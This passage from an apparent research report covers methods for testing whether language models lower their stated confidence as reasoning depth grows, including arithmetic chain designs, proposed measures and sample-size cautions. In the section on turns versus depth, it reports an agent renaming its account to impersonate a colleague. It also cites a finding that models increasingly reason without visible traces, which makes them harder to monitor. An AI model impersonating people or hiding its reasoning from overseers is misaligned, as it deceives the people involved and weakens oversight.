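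Neither a penalty on early commitment nor a reward for progress determines how high confidence should be at the end. Under either method, confidence can rise steadily to 0.77 on one problem and 0.36 on another, or to 0.99 on both. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues describe two benefits of PACR, faster training and higher benchmark scores, but neither is evidence of better calibration.

### Whether trained confidence responds to depth

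None of the results above group problems by the number of steps they require, so they do not show that training makes confidence fall as that number rises. Damani and colleagues varied how much evidence was missing from HotpotQA questions, but every question depends on two passages. Guo, Gu and colleagues included MuSiQue, whose questions have two to four hops, but compared whole datasets rather than questions with different numbers of hops. In their results, overconfident errors fell most on MuSiQue and HotpotQA, which is encouraging for multi-hop questions, though the datasets also differ in other ways. Finlay and colleagues also compared datasets.

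In a few tests, the responses were longer than in training. Jang and colleagues trained on GSM8K and then tested on MATH-500, where responses averaged 559 tokens instead of 289. ECE was 0.178 on MATH-500, three times as high as on GSM8K. Accuracy was 15 points lower on MATH-500, but mean confidence was only about 3 points lower if the model was overconfident at every confidence level on both datasets. The MATH-500 problems are also harder and of different kinds, so the longer reasoning may not have caused the higher ECE.

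Wang, Luo and colleagues limited responses to 8,192 tokens in training and tested several limits on problems from the 2026 AIME competition. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, adding CalibSFT lowered the RLCR model's ECE from 0.227 to 0.110. This suggests that CalibSFT still helps when the limit is slightly higher than in training, but the result combines responses of all lengths, including those short enough for the training limit.

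A lower average ECE doesn't show that a model lowers its confidence as its reasoning chains get longer, because errors at different chain lengths can cancel out in the average.

| | Five steps | Twenty steps | Overall ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77% | 36% | – | – |
| Confidence before training | 97% | 97% | 0.405 | 0.410 |
| Confidence after training, same at every depth | 56.5% | 56.5% | 0 | 0.246 |
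| Confidence after training, matched to depth | 77% | 36% | 0 | 0.204 |

Both trained models have an overall ECE of zero. The calibrated reward is higher for the model that responds to depth, but the model that ignores depth still gains about four-fifths of the possible improvement in the Brier score by lowering its confidence everywhere.

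## How to measure whether confidence keeps up with compounding error

A useful test must distinguish a model that lowers its confidence on problems that need more reasoning steps from one that lowers it on all problems. It should vary the number of steps, keep everything else the same, and compare confidence with accuracy at each number of steps. Anyone with access to a model can run such a test with a short program.

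### Building the problems

Every step should be of the same kind. Sinha and colleagues did this with their running total. The prompt supplies both the facts and the plan, so a model can fail only by carrying out the steps incorrectly. But a model can add numbers in any order, so the steps of a sum need not build on each other. *Zipping the Thought* (2026), which studies training on compressed reasoning traces, instead uses chains of additions, subtractions and multiplications in which each value depends on the one before.

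Such chains need to keep the numbers small, so that the sixteenth step is no harder than the second, and to avoid multiplying by zero, which would erase the effect of every earlier mistake. Both conditions are met if each step multiplies by a number from 2 to 9, adds another number, and keeps the remainder after division by 97. For example, if A is 31, B is 5 × A + 12 and C is 3 × B + 40, then B is 70 and C is 56. All values stay between 0 and 96, so a random guess is right only about 1% of the time. Because 97 is prime, different inputs to a step always give different results, so an error changes the final answer unless a later error happens to cancel it.

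The same list of twenty such steps can be used in the prompt for all four depths. The only change is whether the model must give the value after 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. The steps should be listed in order, so that the prompt shows how many are needed before the model starts.

These depths suit a model that gets each step right about 95% of the time. Many current models would make almost no mistakes in sixteen steps, since GPT-5 managed over 2,100 on the running total. The researcher can estimate a model's reliability per step from a short pilot run and use it to choose the depths. At 99.9% per step, accuracy falls to 90% after about 105 steps and to 40% after about 916, so the researcher needs much longer sheets or a harder kind of step.

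### Asking before and after

The model should give two confidence figures. In one session, with reasoning switched off, it gets the question and estimates its chance of answering correctly if it worked through the steps. In a fresh session, it solves the problem and gives its confidence in its answer. At each depth, the average of each figure should equal the model's accuracy.

Real models can report different confidence at different points in a run. In *Last Step Matters*, Li and colleagues found that research agents had a mean confidence of 77% halfway through their runs and 65% at the end, though only 31% of the runs succeeded. Confidence moved closer to the success rate in the second half, but it was still 34 points too high at the end. Li and colleagues also collected confidence in a separate call after each step. Asking in a second way is a sensible check here too, because the wording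 of the request can change the result.

The model should attempt each question about ten times to give a rough estimate of its success rate on that question. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) used 100 attempts per question and found little benefit in more. If the model gets a question right half the time, an estimate from ten attempts can be off by 31 percentage points, and one from 100 attempts by 10. Ten attempts are enough for averages at each depth, where adding questions helps more than repeating the same ones.

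### Three measures and an example

Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time, never repairs an error, and states the following confidence after reasoning.

| Depth | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Gap (points) | Reliability per step implied by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 5 | 0.975 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 12 | 0.982 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 24 | 0.987 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 42 | 0.991 |

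The gap is the usual overconfidence gap, computed at each depth. The implied reliability answers a different question: how reliable would each step have to be for the stated confidence to be right? If $c_n$ is mean confidence at depth $n$, it is

$$r_n = c_n^{1/n}.$$

The model's confidence implies an error rate of 2.5% per step at depth 2 and 0.9% at depth 16, although the true rate is 5% throughout. The model lowers its confidence as problems get longer, but it behaves as though its steps became more reliable.

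The third measure summarises all the depths in one number. If $a_n$ is accuracy at depth $n$, fit a straight line to $\ln c_n$ against $n$ and another to $\ln a_n$ against $n$, and divide the slopes:

$$\text{discounting ratio} = \frac{\text{slope of } \ln c_n}{\text{slope of } \ln a_n}.$$

In the example, the slopes are −0.0069 for confidence and −0.0510 for accuracy, so the ratio is about 0.14. A ratio of 1 means confidence falls by the same proportion as accuracy, and a ratio of 0 means confidence doesn't change with depth. At 0.14, confidence falls by only 9% when accuracy halves.

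This report proposes the implied reliability and the discounting ratio. They have no track record, and neither should replace the gap. For example, a model that stated confidences of 0.99, 0.89, 0.73 and 0.48 on these problems would have a discounting ratio of about 1, because its confidence is always about 10% higher than its accuracy, but it would still be overconfident at every depth.

The hard-easy slope, which Michael and colleagues used for lifespan guesses, is an existing alternative that measures how fast overconfidence grows with difficulty. If we define difficulty as one minus accuracy, the example has a slope of 0.81, so by this measure too the model makes only a small part of the necessary adjustment. The slope is calculated in percentage points and doesn't require knowing the number of steps. But the discounting ratio suits compounding errors better, because under the product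 rule each step removes a constant proportion of accuracy rather than a constant number of points.

### When the measures mislead

Implied reliability can look wrong when it isn't if a model repairs its errors. In the earlier example of repair, accuracy would be 91%, 86%, 82% and 80% at the four depths, levelling off at 80%. A perfectly calibrated model would state those figures as its confidence, and its implied reliability would rise from 0.955 to 0.986. Implied reliability should therefore be compared with the same root of accuracy, $a_n^{1/n}$, and not with a fixed reliability per step. The ratio is 1 for this model, as it should be, but it becomes unstable when accuracy hardly changes, because it divides by a slope near zero.

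Guessing has a similar effect. If the problems had four answer options and the model guessed at random after an error, its accuracy at depth 16 would be 58% instead of 44%. If it were calibrated, its implied reliability would be 0.967. Requiring an open answer with 97 possible values mostly avoids this.

The ratio should leave out depths where accuracy is near chance. Once a model is guessing, further steps can't make it less accurate, so the slope of accuracy flattens and the ratio can take almost any value. In the experiment by Gan and colleagues, the commercial model Jev was near chance on liar chains by about depth 6. On open questions, accuracy can fall near zero, where a single answer can change its logarithm a lot. Two right answers out of 40 instead of one would change the logarithm by 0.69, nearly as much as the whole fall from 90% to 44%.

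Researchers should also average the confidences before taking the logarithm, not after. A model that checks its work well might state 99% confidence when it is right and 1% when it is wrong. Its mean confidence would be close to its accuracy, but the 1% figures would dominate an average of the logarithms.

### Problems in the data

Problems can get harder with depth for reasons other than the number of steps, such as larger numbers or longer prompts. Even if every step is equally difficult, a model might lower its confidence too little on any hard problem, whatever its length. To check, the researcher can make two-step problems harder until the model gets 44% of them right, the same as at depth 16. Confidence of 86% on both sets would suggest that the model underreacts to difficulty in general. Confidence of 60% on the short problems and 86% on the deep ones would suggest that it neglects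 depth.

A model that habitually gives the same few confidence values can look insensitive to depth. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that models asked for a number from 0 to 100 mostly use two or three values, such as 95 and 100. A model that never goes below 90% can lower its confidence by at most 10%. In the example, even a model that moved from 100% on every depth-2 problem to 90% on every depth-16 problem would have a ratio of only about 0.15. A ratio of 0.14 might therefore reflect a habit of using high numbers more than a failure to notice depth. To check, researchers can publish how often the model uses each value at each depth, and compare stated confidence with agreement among the ten attempts. If agreement falls steeply while stated confidence stays above 90%, the model's samples contain information about depth that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

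Bunching also makes expected calibration error (ECE) depend more on the choice of groups. For GPT-5.2 on a general-knowledge test, *Rescaling confidence* found that ECE differed by up to about 13% between ten groups and twenty.

A single ECE for all depths can hide the problem. If 90% of a benchmark had depth 2 and 10% had depth 16, the model in the example would have an ECE of 0.087, despite its 42-point gap on the deep problems. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence gives a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high, as it is for most models on shallow problems. Opposite errors can also cancel in pooled results. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found that merging the calibration plots of different answer options made calibration look good. On the lifespan task, Claude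 Sonnet 4 was 4 points underconfident on average, but its overconfidence grew with difficulty.

Token limits affect deep problems most, because these usually need longer traces. If the limit cuts off 20% of traces at depth 16 and 55% of the rest are right, accuracy is 44% when the cut traces count as wrong and 55% when they are left out. Counting them as wrong mixes reasoning errors with running out of tokens, while leaving them out may remove the hardest attempts. Chapra and colleagues treated cut-off outputs as missing data, which is reasonable if they are rare. A better solution is to raise the limit until almost no trace reaches it and to publish the share of missing answers at every depth.

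An agent system's final answer may not come from the model. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the logs of 58 failed runs of one agent system. In 26 runs, a content filter stopped the controlling model, and the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. A confidence figure from earlier in such a run can't apply to that answer.

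Models sometimes reach right answers through wrong steps. In the experiment by Chapra and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this for 8% of its right answers when it tracked variables, but 56% when it worked out alliances. A program can check every intermediate value in the arithmetic chains, so researchers can record both whether the answer is right and whether every step is. Stated confidence in the answer should match how often the answer is right, even by luck, while confidence in the reasoning should match how often every step is right.

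Models may also recognise errors that they still make. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had models write logical proofs that a program could check line by line. The models often wrote invalid inferences that they rejected when shown them in isolation. Showing a model its wrong steps in isolation would therefore be informative. If it rejects them but gave its complete answer 95% confidence, it had some ability to detect the errors and failed to use it.

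### How many problems each depth needs

The number of questions at each depth determines how small a gap the test can detect. These are approximate 95% margins of error when accuracy is 50%.

| Questions at each depth | Margin (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±15 | Chapra and colleagues |
| 120 | ±9 | Gan and colleagues |
| 500 | ±4 | – |

Forty questions would easily be enough to detect the 42-point gap at depth 16, but not the 5-point gap at depth 2. Estimating the ratio also takes more than 40 questions at each depth, because with 40, errors in measured accuracy alone could put the example's ratio anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.29. With 400, the range is about 0.12 to 0.16.

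Repeated attempts don't count as new questions. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, warns that treating them as independent understates the error. Suppose a test has 40 sheets with ten attempts each, and the outcomes of two attempts at the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The number of independent answers with the same precision is

$$\frac{40 \times 10}{1 + 9 \times 0.5} \approx 73.$$

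The margin is then about 11 points, not the 5 points that 400 independent answers would give. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such clustered data. A simple alternative is to resample whole questions and recalculate the result many times, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrased questions. Here the researcher should resample whole sheets, each with its questions at all four depths and every attempt. Treating clustered answers as independent seems to be a common mistake, since the same paper cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, which would make the true errors 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as the published ones.

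ECE needs more data than the gap does. *Restoring Calibration* cites theoretical work in which ECE's estimation error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes eight times as many answers, compared with four times for an ordinary average. ECE also can't be negative, so chance alone pushes it up. A perfectly calibrated model that stated 90% on each of 40 questions would have an average ECE of about 0.04. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew random subsets of 50 to 500 questions from one dataset and found that ECE varied much more among the small ones. The gap is therefore the better main measure at each depth, and the Brier score or AUROC can show whether confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones.

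### Why turns and visible reasoning are poor measures of depth

The number of turns an agent takes on an existing benchmark is a poor measure of depth, though it would be easier to use. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) show why in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, which examines 734 tasks from six datasets in which an agent types commands into a computer terminal. They distinguish a task's work, the number of operations it needs, from its depth, the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one output before it can choose the next commands. For example, an agent can put a hundred independent operations into one script and run them in a single turn.

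Researchers estimated a task's depth as the smallest turn limit under which either of two models solved it. They told agents that they had only 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 turns and stopped them at the limit. Of the 296 automatically generated tasks that the main test model could solve, 94% needed at most three turns. One dataset's creators had reported an average of 16.3 turns, but the median depth of its solved tasks was one. In a task of depth one, an agent can issue every command at the start without reading any output.

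Depth also predicted difficulty better than turn counts did. Among tasks made or reviewed by people, greater depth correlated with lower success rates (−0.31) even after Huang and colleagues controlled for the amount of work. The number of turns had no clear relation to success once they controlled for depth. If a study finds steady confidence across tasks of 5 and 15 turns, those tasks might have the same depth, in which case steady confidence could be right.

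This definition measures depth in rounds of interaction, not inferences, so a one-turn task can still require a long deduction before the agent writes its script. Turn limits are a useful check on agent benchmarks, but problems with a known number of inferences are a better test of compounding errors in reasoning.

Failures can also make a run longer. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. In one of their cases, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Those turns did not make the task deeper, but researchers who measured depth by turns would classify it as a deep problem. Accuracy would then appear to fall with depth partly because failed runs are long.

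Counting written steps can also understate the depth of the reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A short trace may therefore come from a problem that took many inferences, most of which the model didn't write down. In that case, the estimated reliability per step will be too low.

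Fixing the number of steps in advance avoids most of this problem. The discounting ratio is also fairly robust to it. If a model always carries out two written steps as one, both slopes change by the same factor and the ratio stays the same. Unwritten reasoning is a bigger problem for the forecast made before thinking, because a model may solve a two-step problem before it gives its forecast. Researchers can check for this by asking for the answer with reasoning switched off. If the model gets most two-step problems right that way, its "forecast" for those problems may be confidence in an answer it has already found.

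### Judging a training fix

A training method that makes confidence respond to depth should also work at depths the model wasn't trained on. In the example below, two models trained on depths 2, 4 and 8 are both perfectly calibrated at those depths. One has learned how confidence should fall with each step, while the other has learned only the right confidence for each training depth and repeats its depth-8 confidence for anything longer.

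| Depth | In training? | Accuracy | Confidence, learned rule | Confidence, memorised figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 | yes | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 8 | yes | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 16 | no | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| 32 | no | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.66 |

Only the last two rows distinguish them. Researchers already split depths this way to study accuracy. *Zipping the Thought* trained models on chains of 8, 16 and 24 operations and tested them on 32 to 104. Gan and colleagues trained on puzzles up to depth 8, and their model, SanSi, stayed at least 75% accurate on liar chains at every depth up to 11. A model that can solve problems deeper than those it trained on should also be more confident on them, so the right confidence at a new depth has to come from accuracy measured at that depth, not from the old curve.

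The test should also include a kind of task the model wasn't trained on, such as tracking objects as people swap them. The small Qwen model that Gan and colleagues trained was close to calibrated on long liar chains but not on long object swaps, so success on one task is weak evidence of a general ability to account for depth. The model should see no examples of the new task that include confidence figures, since a few might be enough for it to learn the right range.

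Every calibration result should be reported with accuracy. Suppose training raises accuracy at depth 16 from 44% to 80% and leaves confidence at 86%. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 42 points to 6, although the model hasn't learned to adjust its confidence. Lengthening the problems until accuracy falls back to 44%, which would take about 59 steps at the new per-step reliability, shows whether the overconfidence remains. If confidence is still 86% at that length, the model is as overconfident as before, but on longer problems.

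Training can also improve calibration while lowering accuracy, and a small test may miss the drop. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 44% to 39% with 80% power takes about 1,500 questions per model if the two models get different questions. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces that number, because question difficulty then affects both alike. It also helps to compare two runs of the original model, as *A Calibrated Instrument* does. If those runs differ by 5 points, a 5-point improvement after training is no evidence that the method works.
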